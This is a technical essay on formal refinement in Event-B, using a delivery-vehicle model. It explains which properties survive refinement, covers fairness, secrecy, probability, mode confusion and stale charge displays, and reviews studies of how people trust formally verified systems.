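A *run* of a machine is one possible sequence of its states and events. An abstract machine has many runs because the modeller has left many choices open. Refinement mostly narrows those choices, which removes runs. For instance, the commitment machine forbids a 15-unit drive that the battery machine allowed, because the drive would use charge reserved for the groceries. Whether a guarantee carries over therefore depends on whether removing runs can break it.

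*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) states the basic rule in a logic for systems that combine software with physical processes. There, a program α refines a program β if β can reach every state that α can reach. Any condition that holds for all outcomes of β therefore holds for all outcomes of α. But if the condition holds for only some outcomes of β, it may not hold for any outcome of α, because the refinement may have removed those outcomes.

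### Safety

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as the vehicle's charge falling below zero. It survives refinement because the step-by-step matching in the refinement proof would turn any bad run of the refined machine into a bad run of the abstract one. If the gluing invariants are strong enough, the modeller can keep refining the vehicle model without proving the property again.

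### Liveness and availability

A liveness property says that something good eventually happens, such as the groceries arriving once the vehicle has committed to bringing them. Standard Event-B refinement doesn't preserve liveness properties. The mistyped guard that requires 200 units from a 100-unit battery correctly refines the intended guard because it is stronger, but the vehicle never delivers anything. Hoang (2013) warns that methods focused on safety can produce a design "so safe that it becomes unusable". He cites a survey in which liveness properties made up 45% of all system properties.

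Refinement in Event-B can lose the guarantee of delivery because Event-B's obligations only compare individual steps. They allow the detailed machine to stop where the abstract one would have continued, or to go on forever with new events that the abstract machine doesn't contain. Either way, the detailed machine has a complete run that matches no complete run of the abstract one. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, say that refinement never invalidates a property that can be judged one run at a time, including liveness, but they define refinement differently. They treat a system as a set of complete, infinite runs, in which a run that stops repeats its last state forever, and a refinement as a subset of those runs. If every abstract run includes a delivery, every run in the subset does too.

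*Foundations for using Linear Temporal Logic in Event-B refinement*, by Hoang, Schneider and colleagues, describes an abstract machine for a lift that always returns to the ground floor after going to the top. A refinement adds events for opening and closing the doors, and the lift can move only while they are closed. The refinement is valid, but the lift may never return to the ground floor, because the doors may open and close forever at the top floor or the machine may deadlock with the doors open.

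The delivery vehicle runs into similar trouble when the modeller adds loading. With one vehicle and one order at a time, the next refinement of the commitment machine could contain these events:

```
VARIABLES  loaded, open     each TRUE or FALSE   (open refers to the shop)

  load      new:              when the order is committed, open = TRUE
                                   and loaded = FALSE
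                              then loaded := TRUE
  deliver   refines deliver:  when the order is committed and loaded = TRUE
                              then as before, and loaded := FALSE
  shut      new:              when open = TRUE   then open := FALSE
  reopen    new:              when open = FALSE  then open := TRUE
```

Suppose the modeller forgets *reopen*. Once the shop has shut, an unloaded vehicle will never deliver. Proving *deadlock freedom*, that some event is always possible, doesn't reveal the mistake, because the vehicle can go on recharging forever while the groceries stay in the shop. (Sayar, Messe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, list deadlock freedom as a kind of availability, but the customer would not call this vehicle available.)

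Hoang and Schneider's paper uses a stronger obligation from Abrial's book, which the modeller proves for each abstract event that matters:

```
I(a),  J(a, c),  the abstract event's guard is true
⊢
the guard of one of its refinements is true,  or the guard of a new event is true
```

Without *reopen*, this fails for *deliver* when the order is committed, the vehicle is empty and the shop is shut. Adding *reopen* makes it hold, because that event can occur in this state. But the shop can now shut and reopen forever without the vehicle loading.

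No variant can rule this out, because shutting and reopening, like committing and cancelling, returns the machine to the same state. The modeller can't reasonably forbid the repetition either, because the shop's opening hours aren't part of the vehicle's design. *The Unit-B Method* (2018) points out that an Event-B refinement no longer preserves liveness if it needs a new event without a variant, perhaps to represent the environment. The paper proposes a related method whose refinements preserve liveness as well as safety.

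Hoang and colleagues prove that many temporal properties carry over if all new events come to an end. The last machine must be deadlock-free and every new event must have received a variant by then, but intermediate machines may deadlock. For formulas with negation, the gluing invariant must also match each detailed state with only one abstract state. Unlike the earlier one-sided version, the vehicle's *glue* does this, because the charge determines exactly which tasks the vehicle can do.

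Their main example is a vending machine developed in five versions. The first has only three states, so ProB can confirm that every selection eventually leads to an item. The last has infinitely many states, which ProB can't search exhaustively, but the property carries over to it. The property doesn't hold in the third and fourth versions, where a customer can go on inserting money forever. Rodin discharged 97 of the development's 99 proof obligations automatically, but these obligations don't include the temporal properties that ProB checked.

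### Fairness

For the shop, the modeller needs assumptions about which choices the surroundings and the vehicle can put off forever. *Weak fairness* for an event means that if the event stays possible from some point on, it happens infinitely often. *Strong fairness* means that the event happens infinitely often if it becomes possible infinitely often, even if it doesn't stay possible.

In the commitment machine, weak fairness for *deliver* is enough. A committed order stays committed until the vehicle delivers it, so the delivery remains possible and must eventually happen. After the refinement, *deliver* isn't possible until the vehicle has loaded, and the modeller needs three assumptions:

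- weak fairness for *reopen*, so the shop doesn't stay shut forever,
- strong fairness for *load*, so the vehicle doesn't miss the opening hours every time,
- weak fairness for *deliver*, so a loaded vehicle doesn't put off the delivery forever.

To see that these are sufficient, suppose a committed order never arrives. If the vehicle had loaded it, delivery would have stayed possible and would have happened, so the vehicle never loads it. But the shop can't stay shut forever, so it is open, and loading is possible, infinitely often. By strong fairness the vehicle eventually loads the order, which is a contradiction. Weak fairness for *load* would not be enough, because the shop might shut each time just before the vehicle arrived.

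*A fairness-based refinement strategy to transform liveness properties in Event-B models* (Zhu, Butler and colleagues, 2023) develops general rules for replacing or strengthening fairness assumptions in this way during refinement, and demonstrates them on a protocol that retransmits messages. The rules also require relative deadlock freedom and a conditional form of the requirement that new events come to an end. A liveness proof obtained this way rests on additional assumptions, which in the vehicle's case are about the shop and the dispatcher.

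"Eventually" also sets no deadline, so a grocery delivery next year would satisfy the property. The customer probably means "by six o'clock", which is a safety property because a run has violated it once the clock passes six without a delivery. It therefore survives refinement in the usual way. But a model whose clock stops at 5:59 satisfies it too, so the modeller also has to prove that time keeps advancing, which is a liveness property. *Reasoning About Real-Time Systems in Event-B Models with Fairness Assumptions* (Zhu, Butler and colleagues, 2021) studies timed properties of this kind.

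### Keeping every possible sequence of events

Stock, Leuschel and Mashkoor (2025), in *Failure divergence refinement for Event-B*, describe an automatic check for unwanted stops and endless loops. A *failure* is a sequence of events together with the set of events impossible after it. *Divergence* means that new events can form a loop. A detailed machine passes if it has no such loop and if each of its failures is also a failure of the abstract machine once the checker has removed the new events and restored the old names. The check compares failures only in *stable* states, where no new event is possible. Otherwise it would wrongly reject a machine that still has to load before it can deliver.

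Both versions of the shop fail. Without *reopen*, the vehicle can reach a stable state where delivery is impossible, although the abstract machine allows delivery. With *reopen*, the shop's two events form a loop. The ProB-based tool reports a sequence of events that leads to the fault, which is usually easier to understand than a failed proof.

For machines that pass, Stock and colleagues prove that every sequence of events in the abstract machine still has a counterpart in the detailed one, which standard refinement does not guarantee. The proof requires finite state spaces and witnesses with a single solution. The events so far must also determine which events are possible next in the abstract machine. The battery machine violates this last condition. After a full vehicle drives 70 units and recharges, it may have anything from 30 to 100 units, so these two events don't determine whether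 the customer can rely on it for the groceries. Stock and colleagues fix this by making an event's result a parameter, in this case replacing "recharge" with events such as "recharge to 80".

They tested the check on two published case studies. In a railway model, it found a new event that could repeat forever without changing anything, and an abstraction that allowed more combinations of routes than its refinement did. They corrected both. In a model of a dialysis machine, an event that set the patient's values could repeat without limit. They allowed it to happen only once, and the model then passed. The same repair would let the shop shut only once, so the method seems better suited to a system's internal design than to surroundings that keep changing.

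The dialysis check took about four seconds for a machine with almost 17,000 states, while a check of ordinary trace refinement took about half a second. Memory use grows with the number of states, and the general problem is PSPACE-hard. The modeller also has to choose fixed sizes for the fleet and the battery, which a refinement proof doesn't require.

Some refinements fail this check because they remove behaviour on purpose. If the modeller treats drives of different lengths as different events, the commitment machine fails because it forbids the 15-unit drive. That prohibition protects the grocery order, so the modeller should use the check only for refinements that aren't supposed to remove behaviour.

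### Strategic ability

Suppose the vehicle can cross a river by a bridge or through a tunnel, and the app lets the customer choose:

```
send:  any r  when r ∈ {bridge, tunnel}  then route := r
```

A refinement that adds the guard r = bridge satisfies guard strengthening and keeps every invariant, and the parcel still arrives. But the customer can no longer send it through the tunnel, which may matter to her if the bridge is cobbled and the parcel is fragile.

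Event-B doesn't record who chooses r. If the vehicle's route planner chooses, dropping the tunnel is an ordinary design decision. If road closures force the route, dropping the tunnel amounts to assuming that the bridge is always open. If the customer chooses, she loses an option. The proof obligations are the same in all three cases.

Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, in *Alternating Refinement Relations*, noticed that traditional refinement lets a component pass by constraining its environment, for instance by refusing its inputs. In their model, every agent chooses a set of possible next states, and the choices of all agents together leave exactly one. They define *alternating simulation* for a chosen group of agents as a game between an antagonist and a protagonist. For the customer and the missing tunnel, it goes like this:

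1. The antagonist makes a choice for the customer in the abstract system, and picks the tunnel.
2. The protagonist must answer with a choice for the customer in the detailed system, where only the bridge is available.
3. The antagonist settles everyone else's choices in the detailed system, and the parcel goes over the bridge.
4. The protagonist must settle everyone else's choices in the abstract system so that the result looks the same. This is impossible because the customer has already chosen the tunnel there.

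The protagonist loses, so the refinement does not preserve the customer's abilities. If the protagonist can keep answering forever, the detailed system preserves everything the group can enforce. Alur and colleagues prove that the protagonist can do this exactly when every statement about what the group can bring about, within a fragment of alternating-time temporal logic, remains true in the detailed system if it is true in the abstract one. For finite systems, a program can determine who wins the game in polynomial time.

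The game also detects a subtler loss. Suppose the refinement keeps both routes but lets the route planner choose between them. Every sequence of events is still possible, so the refinement would pass the check by Stock and colleagues. But the customer can no longer make the vehicle use the tunnel, and the antagonist wins by choosing the bridge on the planner's behalf.

Each group needs its own check. Alur and colleagues show that a refinement can preserve what two groups can do separately without preserving what they can do together. It can also preserve what a group can do without preserving what a smaller group within it can do. For a delivery, the modeller might check the customer, the vehicle and the two together. A check for the traffic would reveal whether the detailed model contains an unstated assumption that the roads are clear.

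This matters for actual trust, which depends on the trustee's ability. In the Event-B vehicle model, *able* means only that the battery holds enough charge. If a refinement disables *deliver*, the battery may still hold enough charge and the invariant *backed* still holds, but the vehicle has no action that delivers the groceries. Alternating simulation for the vehicle would catch this. But it matches steps one to one, so the modeller has to allow idle steps in the abstract model before splitting a delivery into loading and driving.

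### Knowledge and secrecy

Removing runs tends to increase what people know. The customer whose app displays only a photograph can't tell 20 units of charge from 50, so she doesn't know that the vehicle can make a 30-unit delivery. If a refinement adds a rule that no vehicle leaves the depot with less than 30 units, the 20-unit state disappears and she knows the vehicle can make the delivery, although her display hasn't changed.

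This kind of knowledge survives refinement under two conditions. She must know the depot's rule, because the formal definition of knowledge assumes that people know which states are possible. The app must also still distinguish the states it distinguished before. If the abstract app displays the current charge but the refined app updates it only once an hour, the refined app may show 50 for a vehicle whose charge has since fallen to 20. The trust formula combines knowledge with ability, so it is preserved only if the app still distinguishes the relevant states and the vehicle keeps its abilities in all of them.

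What helps the customer can also help an outsider. Suppose a neighbour can see which route the vehicle takes but not whether it is carrying groceries or medicine:

```
abstract:   route := bridge or tunnel
refined:    route := tunnel if the parcel is medicine, otherwise bridge
```

The abstract machine allows both routes for both parcels, so this is a correct refinement. But the neighbour can now tell from the route what the customer ordered. In *The Shadow Knows*, Morgan discusses the simplest form of this *refinement paradox*, in which a program that may choose any value for a visible variable is refined into one that copies a secret into it.

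No single run reveals the leak. An outsider who sees a vehicle use the tunnel can't tell that it carries medicine if vehicles with groceries use the tunnel too. Clarkson and Schneider call a property that depends on the whole set of runs a *hyperproperty*. Many secrecy requirements are hyperproperties of the form "for every run with medicine there is a run with groceries that looks the same to an outsider". A refinement can break such a requirement by removing the runs with groceries.

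Morgan fixes this by tracking what the outsider considers possible. He adds a third variable, the *shadow*, to the visible and hidden ones. It contains every value the hidden variable might have, given the program and everything the outsider has seen. After the abstract event, the shadow still contains both groceries and medicine. After the refined event, the outsider sees a vehicle in the tunnel and can rule out groceries, so the shadow contains only medicine. Morgan permits only refinements that preserve the outsider's ignorance, so he rejects this one.

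The outsider in Morgan's model also remembers earlier values. If the app briefly displays the secret and then overwrites it with zero, the shadow stays small. Morgan accepts that a rule forbidding every refinement would trivially preserve ignorance. He derives the Dining Cryptographers protocol to show that his rule still allows useful developments. In this standard example, a group learns whether one of its members paid for dinner but not which one.

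The modeller could instead require, for example, that *every* pair of runs with the same publicly known circumstances look the same to outsiders. Refinement can't break this stronger secrecy property, because a violation would be two such runs that look different, and removing runs can't create that pair. The vehicle would then have to choose its route by something public, such as the day of the week, so the abstract event could no longer leave the choice open. Clarkson and Schneider identify a broad class of hyperproperties, including all their safety hyperproperties, for which ordinary refinement is valid.

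Requiring such strong properties can rule out secure systems. Murray and Lowe point out in *On Refinement-Closed Security Properties and Nondeterministic Compositions* that some refinements of a model don't correspond to any possible implementation. A property that must hold for every refinement may therefore fail because of behaviour that no real system could have. Compilation, the last step before deployment, poses the same problem because optimised code may leak something that the source program concealed. HyperQB's *Secrecy-preserving Refinement (NuSMV)* presents a separate condition for this step, which is that some mapping from the source to the compiled code must preserve secrecy.

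### Probability

The customer might be satisfied if the vehicle delivers 99 times in 100. Standard Event-B can express only that an outcome is possible or impossible:

```
deliver:  outcome := arrived or failed
```

This allows a vehicle that always arrives, one that never does, and anything in between, so a refinement may replace the action with outcome := failed. Refinement need not preserve the proportion of runs in which the vehicle arrives either. If the model distinguishes 100 weather conditions and the vehicle arrives in 99 of them, a refinement may keep only the one in which it doesn't. Clarkson and Schneider accordingly classify the percentage of requests served in time, taken over all runs, as a hyperproperty.

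The abstract event therefore has to state a probability, such as "arrived with probability at least 0.99". A detailed event refines it if the probability of arrival is at least 0.99 for every way of settling the remaining open choices. A vehicle that arrives with probability 0.995 passes, but one that arrives with probability 0.95 does not. Ordinary refinement doesn't distinguish between them because both vehicles can arrive and both can fail.

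Removing an open choice is still harmless under this definition. If the vehicle arrives with probability 0.995 over the bridge and 0.95 through the tunnel, the guaranteed probability is only 0.95 while the route is undecided. Choosing the bridge raises it to 0.995.

Splitting the trip into smaller steps takes more care, because the modeller has to divide the allowed failures among the steps, much as the commitment machine divides the battery's charge. If collecting the groceries and driving to the customer each fail at most five times in 1,000, the whole delivery fails at most ten times in 1,000, which just meets the requirement. If a third step can also fail five times in 1,000, the total may reach 15, and the proof fails unless the modeller finds a better bound.

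The table compares these guarantees under Event-B's standard refinement obligations.

| Property | Example | Does it survive? | Extra proof needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | The charge never falls below zero | Yes | None |
| Deadlock freedom | Some event is always possible | Not automatically | At least one guard is true in every reachable state |
| Liveness | A committed order eventually arrives | Not automatically | The delivery or a step towards it stays possible, and new events end or satisfy fairness assumptions |
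| Possible sequences of events | The vehicle can still make a 15-unit drive | Not automatically | Failure-divergence refinement, with finite states and its determinism conditions |
| Strategic ability | The customer can have the parcel sent through the tunnel | Not automatically | Alternating simulation for each group whose powers matter |
| Knowledge | The customer knows that the charge is sufficient | Yes, if she knows the rules and her display remains as informative | The display still distinguishes the relevant states |
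| Secrecy | A neighbour can't tell medicine from groceries | Not automatically | Ignorance-preserving refinement, or a property of every pair of runs |
| Probability | The vehicle delivers 99 times in 100 | Standard Event-B can't express it | Probabilistic refinement with a bound for each step |

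## Putting the human partner into the proof

In the vehicle model, the customer is only a name in a set. The machine records which vehicles she trusts, but not what she sees, what she believes or whether she is at home when her groceries arrive. To prove something about the customer and the vehicle together, the modeller also has to describe what she may do, and the guarantee depends heavily on that description.

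### What the proof assumes about people

The most cautious description of the customer lets her do anything. The event *commit* already works this way, since any person may try to place any order at any time and the app refuses the ones the vehicle can't take. The battery invariants therefore hold even if she orders twice by accident or a child uses her phone, because they don't depend on any assumption about her. But this description also lets her leave the vehicle standing outside all evening, so nobody can prove that the groceries reach her kitchen.

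A modeller using Event-B can easily assume more than this without noticing, because a guard looks the same whether a person or a device has to respect it. The app checks the guard of *commit*. Suppose the modeller adds an event in which the customer opens the vehicle's hatch, with the guard that the vehicle has stopped. Unless a lock keeps the hatch shut while the vehicle moves, the proof relies on her waiting. Developers have used both Event-B and the older B method for human-machine interfaces, and anyone reading such a model should check whether a device enforces each guard on a human action.

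Sometimes the modeller has to assume that people follow a procedure. Suppose the vehicle can call a remote driver when a parked lorry blocks the road, and the company requires its drivers to take over within ten seconds. At 5 metres per second, the vehicle can travel 50 metres before the driver takes over. If the driver then needs another 10 metres to stop, the vehicle must call at least 60 metres before the lorry. If its cameras recognise obstacles only from 50 metres away, it must travel at no more than 4 metres per second. With these numbers in the guards, the modeller can prove that the vehicle never hits the lorry, provided that drivers always respond in time. If the vehicle calls from 60 metres away at 5 metres per second and the driver takes 12 seconds, it reaches the lorry just as the driver takes over.

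The vehicle would be safer if it braked by itself when nobody has taken over by the time it is 10 metres from the obstacle. The proof that it never hits the lorry would then no longer depend on the ten-second assumption. The delivery would still depend on the driver, but a late response would delay it rather than cause damage. Modellers can often move an assumption about people from a safety property to a liveness property in this way, and doing so is usually worth the extra braking.

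Drivers also make mistakes that a time limit doesn't describe. Bolton and Bass (2010), in *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model*, combined methods from human factors engineering and formal verification to check how a person interacts with a programmable device. Bolton, Houser and Molinaro (2019), in *A formal method for assessing the impact of task-based erroneous human behavior*, went further by adding errors to the task description. They built on the Enhanced Operator Function Model, a notation that breaks a person's task into activities and finally into single actions. A program called a model checker then searches the reachable states for an error that makes the whole system unsafe.

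For the remote driver, the task might consist of checking the camera picture, taking control, steering round the lorry and handing control back. A driver who forgets the first step may hit a cyclist, and one who forgets the last leaves the vehicle standing in the road. If the driver can omit any combination of the four steps, the task has 16 versions, including the correct one. If the driver can omit at most one, it has five. Repeated steps and steps in the wrong order add many more, so the modeller has to decide which errors to include. The resulting guarantee covers only the correct procedure and those errors.

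Bolton and colleagues applied their method to the firing procedures of an Apache helicopter, among other cases, and found both known and previously unknown failures.

### Probabilities measured from people

The company could measure how often drivers respond within ten seconds instead of assuming they always do. If they respond in time to 99% of calls and the fleet makes 200 calls a day, about two responses a day will be late. Suppose 99.9% of responses come within 14 seconds. Calling 80 metres ahead instead of 60 would then reduce late responses to about one every five days.

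Software for *controller synthesis*, which computes a controller from a specification and a model of its surroundings, can do this kind of calculation. With a ten-second driver in the model, the software could work backwards from the collision to find the 60 metres. With a probabilistic driver, it could look for a distance that keeps the risk below a set bound. In the autonomous-driving project that Acikmese describes, researchers planned to synthesise controllers with models of human behaviour, derived from experiments on how people control complex systems such as cars. They wanted to test the tools in a virtual facility, but the project summary lists only aims, not results.

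A model of the person can also include trust. *When To Seek Help* (2024) studies people who supervise an autonomous system and describes trust as either high or low, with a probability of relying on the system in each case. If someone relies on it 90% of the time when trust is high and 50% when trust is low, and the two are equally likely, the model predicts reliance 70% of the time. In the accompanying survey, the estimated relationship was:

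```
reliance rating = 0.63 × trust rating + 3.27
```

Nobody chose the three lowest trust ratings, so the line is unreliable for people who strongly distrust the system. Reliance ratings also varied more among people with lower trust. Both ratings are self-reported, and a supervisor who reports relying on a machine may still keep a hand on the controls.

A guarantee based on such data describes a population. It can suit a company that runs a thousand deliveries a day, but it doesn't predict how one customer or her driver will behave this evening. It also goes out of date when the company hires new drivers or gives the existing ones more vehicles to watch.

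### Mode confusion

People can follow a procedure perfectly and still go wrong because they are mistaken about what the machine is doing. Many machines have *modes*, which determine how they behave and what a command does. *Mode confusion* occurs when the machine is in a different mode from the one its operator assumes. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) showed how to search for mode confusion automatically. Rushby describes both the machine and the operator's mental model of it as state machines, runs them side by side on every possible sequence of events, and looks for a state in which they disagree.

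His example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One captain had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. He entered that altitude, which armed the autopilot's *capture* function so that the aircraft would level off there. As the aircraft got close, the autopilot switched to a mode for levelling off smoothly, which disarmed capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This put the autopilot back into a climbing mode, now with no altitude at which to stop. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said "Oops, it didn't arm", and he levelled it off at about 5,500 feet. The only sign of the problem had been a small window on the display going blank.

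Rushby assumed a simple mental model, in which capture stays on until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot turns it off. It agrees with the autopilot if the following is true:

```
pilot believes capture is on  =  (capture is armed  or  autopilot is levelling off)
```

Murφ, a program that explores all reachable states, found this violation in 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz computer:

| Event | Autopilot's pitch mode | Capture armed | Pilot believes capture is on |
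| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | climbing | no | no |
| Pilot arms capture | climbing | yes | yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | levelling off | no | yes |
| Pilot selects a climb rate | climbing | no | yes |

In the third row the two still agree, because the autopilot is levelling off. The pilot's next action separates them.

The formula serves the same purpose as a gluing invariant, with the mental model as the abstract machine and the autopilot as the detailed one. Rushby describes the method as checking a simulation relation between two systems. But nobody can look up a pilot's mental model. Rushby argues that this isn't a serious obstacle when the aim is to find faults, because human-factors specialists or training materials can supply a plausible model, and a design that conflicts with a plausible model deserves attention.

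Repairing the design took several attempts. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had found the same fault by hand and suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft holds its altitude. When Rushby made that change, Murφ found that a pilot who pressed "altitude hold" during the climb would disarm capture without expecting to. He undid that part of the change, and Murφ then found that if the pilot pressed the capture button a second time while the aircraft was levelling off, the mode would turn off but the aircraft would continue to level off. After he made the autopilot ignore the button during that phase, Murφ explored all seven reachable states and found no disagreement.

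Rushby then made the pilot forgetful by adding an event that can flip the pilot's belief at any moment, which produced many errors. He added a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, and a rule that the pilot checks it before every action. He also required agreement only after the pilot's own actions, since a wrong belief does no harm until somebody acts on it. With these changes, the errors disappeared. The design is therefore free of this kind of surprise if the pilot either follows the light or never forgets.

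A display can also make it impossible for operators to predict what the automation will do. Rushby mentions an autopilot, described by Degani and Heymann, whose operators could not accurately predict the consequences of certain actions. Even with a good display, his method doesn't cover a pilot who is too busy to look at the display or who recalls the wrong mental model under stress. He used the autopilot only to explain the approach, and he didn't know whether his small model matched the real system.

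### Interfaces that a person can fully control

Rushby starts from a mental model and checks the machine against it. One can also start from the machine and ask whether any mental model would be good enough. Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur (2014), in *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, define what "good enough" means. They distinguish *commands*, which the user gives, from *observations*, which the machine produces and the user can notice, and from internal actions, which the user can't see. A mental model allows *full control* if, after every sequence of commands and observations that both the system and the mental model allow:

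```
commands possible on the system      =  commands possible in the mental model
observations possible on the system  ⊆  observations possible in the mental model
```

The commands the user expects to work must be exactly the ones that do. The condition on observations is weaker. She must be prepared for every message that can come, but she may also be prepared for messages that never do.

Suppose the customer can cancel an order until the vehicle has loaded the groceries, but the app doesn't show when that happens. After she orders, cancelling sometimes works and sometimes doesn't, although she has seen exactly the same things in both cases. Any mental model has only one state for that point, and that state either includes the command "cancel" or doesn't. No mental model can therefore give her full control, so training can't solve the problem. The company could message her when the vehicle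 has loaded, which turns an internal action into an observation, or it could accept cancellations after loading too.

Combéfis and colleagues call a system *fc-deterministic* if its unpredictable behaviour never interferes with control in this way. Such a system always has a full-control mental model. Their algorithms generate the smallest one, which could serve as the basis for a user manual if it is small enough. If it is huge, people will probably struggle with the machine. When no full-control model exists, the program gives an example of an interaction that goes wrong.

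They tried the approach on an autopilot from ADEPT, a NASA tool for prototyping interfaces, but their techniques could not handle the full model. In his thesis, Combéfis reports that the method can find both known and new automation surprises. The mental model is an ideal, however. Combéfis and colleagues don't model a user who gets distracted and misses a message, so the customer who leaves her phone in another room has full control in the model but not in practice.

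### A display that may be out of date

The customer's app has a similar weakness, because the vehicle doesn't report its charge continuously. Suppose up to 8 units can drain between readings. The last reading was 62, and the vehicle has since used 8 units, so its real charge is 54. An app that checked orders against that reading would accept the pharmacy run, which needs 55 units, and the vehicle would fall one unit short.

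The next refinement of the commitment machine therefore separates the real charge from what the app displays:

```
VARIABLES   as before, and reading(v), the last charge level the vehicle reported
DEFINITION  shown(v) = reading(v) − 8,  or 0 if that would be negative

INVARIANT   delay:  reading(v) ≤ charge(v) + 8

EVENTS
  initialisation:  as before, with reading(v) := capacity

  report    new:              any v  when reading(v) ≠ charge(v)
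                              then reading(v) := charge(v)

  commit    refines commit:   any p, v, t
                              when (p, v, t) ∉ committed
                                   and cost(t) ≤ shown(v) − reserved(v)
                              then as before

  drive     refines drive:    any v, d
                              when 1 ≤ d ≤ charge(v) − reserved(v)
                                   and reading(v) ≤ charge(v) − d + 8
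                              then as before

  deliver   refines deliver:  as before, and reading(v) := charge(v) − cost(t)

  recharge  as before
```

The property that matters to the customer is that the app never overstates the charge, or shown(v) ≤ charge(v). It follows directly from *delay*:

```
if reading(v) ≥ 8:   shown(v) = reading(v) − 8  ≤  charge(v) + 8 − 8  =  charge(v)
otherwise:           shown(v) = 0               ≤  charge(v)
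```

The remaining step is to prove that every event preserves *delay*. Reporting and delivering both set the reading to the new charge. Recharging can only raise the charge, which makes the inequality easier to satisfy. The second condition in the guard for driving is exactly what the invariant requires after the drive. Committing changes neither the reading nor the charge.

*Commit* also has to satisfy guard strengthening. If the cost is at most shown(v) − reserved(v), it is at most charge(v) − reserved(v), which is the old guard. This proof would fail if the guard used the raw reading instead of shown(v), and the pharmacy run is the counterexample. The new event *report* changes only the new variable, and it can't repeat forever without other events occurring, because each report reduces the number of vehicles whose reading is out of date.

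With a last reading of 62 and nothing reserved, the app displays 54:

| Real charge | Displayed | Grocery run (40 units) | Pharmacy run (55 units) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 62 | 54 | accepted | refused, though possible |
| 55 | 54 | accepted | refused, though possible |
| 54 | 54 | accepted | refused, and impossible |

The customer can't tell these rows apart, and in all of them the vehicle has enough charge for the groceries. She therefore knows, in the formal sense of Akintunde and colleagues, that it has enough. She doesn't know this about the medicine, because in one of the rows the charge is too low. With readings this old, 54 is the highest number the display can show without sometimes overstating the charge.

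The drawback is that the app refuses the pharmacy run. It would also never accept a run that needs 95 units, because a full battery of 100 units appears as 92, even though a fully charged vehicle could make the run. All the proofs would still succeed, so the modeller should also test whether the app can ever accept each task.

The company could reduce the margin by having the vehicle report after every 4 units. The app would then display 58 and accept the pharmacy run, but the vehicle would send twice as many messages. Alternatively, the app could request a new reading when the customer orders and keep the vehicle parked until it has processed the order. This would remove the need for a margin, but the customer would have to wait for the reply and couldn't order from a vehicle without a signal.

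There is also a less obvious problem with the display. Suppose the vehicle has committed to the grocery run, which reserves 40 units. It may use its other 22 units for driving, after which it reports a charge of 40 and the app displays 32. The vehicle can still make the delivery, but a customer who compares 32 with the 40 units it needs may well give up and drive to the shop. So the modeller should change the definition:

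```
shown(v) = the larger of  reading(v) − 8  and  reserved(v)
```

The app now displays 40. It still never overstates the charge, because an invariant of the commitment machine already guarantees that the reserved energy is in the battery. The first version was just as safe, but it could have led a careful customer to distrust a vehicle that was going to deliver.

All of this depends on the limit of 8 units. The vehicle can enforce it while driving by stopping when a report doesn't get through. It can't stop its battery from losing charge in the cold while parked, so for that case the limit remains an assumption. A delivery counts as a single event here, so if a later refinement splits it into stages, the vehicle will have to report along the way as well.

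### Whether people rely on the system appropriately

An accurate display gives the customer the information she needs to rely on the vehicle appropriately, but she may ignore it, or send the vehicle simply because it came on time last week. Experiments are needed to find out whether a proof changes her behaviour.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, tested how people respond to a formal guarantee. In an online study, they asked 520 people to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. One group got an automated adviser with no information about its quality. A second group read that the same adviser had a certificate from TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, and a third read that computers had formally proved it works correctly. A fourth group got a human adviser.

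| Adviser | Trust (1–5) | Feeling of understanding the adviser (1–5) | Mean investment | Median investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated, no quality information | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Automated, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Automated, formally verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Trust and the amount invested did not differ significantly across the three automated advisers. Tausch and colleagues see the higher median investment with the verified adviser as a hint that proofs affect behaviour without affecting reported trust. That is possible, but people favoured round sums, which can shift a median sharply, and a rank-based test also showed no significant difference (p = 0.42). The one clear effect of the guarantee was that people who read about the proof felt they understood the adviser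 better than people who got no quality information, although the proof had hardly been explained to them.

Participants then learned how the investment had done after five years. Half read that it had gained 10% a year and half that it had lost 3% a year, partly because of the market. These results changed their opinions far more than the proof had. They rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss. As Tausch and colleagues point out, an investment result is weak evidence of an adviser's quality. A typical proof in this area would show that cautious clients always get low-risk portfolios, and a loss in a bad year would not contradict that proof.

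The study has limits, since nobody could lose real money and it described the guarantee only in general terms. The more important limit for studying appropriate reliance is that there was no correct amount to invest. Even if the proof had persuaded everyone to invest €20,000 more, we wouldn't know whether they were relying on the adviser more appropriately.

The researchers also summarise earlier work by some of them that found the same gap between what people say and what affects them. People rated a formal verification seal for AI as more important than seals about transparency or training data, but a seal promising a mathematical proof didn't increase their trust.

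Proofs may have more effect when people can connect them to something they understand. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' mathematical proofs from ordinary language into Lean and checks them. When students were unsure of a proof, labelling the whole proof as verified didn't immediately make them more confident. Their confidence rose substantially once they had checked that each translated step matched what they had meant. It rose especially when the system verified a step they were worried about, warned that the step made a large jump, and explained the missing details.

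The interviews and ratings came from students and concerned proofs they could follow, so we shouldn't expect a customer to read through a delivery vehicle's invariants. But she could follow a short explanation like "The last reading was 62. We subtract 8 because it may be out of date. Your delivery needs 40." This would tell her what has been proved and which assumption to doubt if the vehicle stops halfway.

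*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 22 of 63 people who briefly tried an AI system for reviewing scientific literature said they would accept its summaries and reports without additional checking. Most participants found the system easy to use, and the study suggests that fluent, well-structured output may make people feel less need to check. Non-researchers were somewhat more willing to trust the output than researchers (43.5% against 30.0%), though the groups were too small to conclude much. A pleasant delivery app with a "formally verified" badge could similarly lead customers to stop checking the charge.

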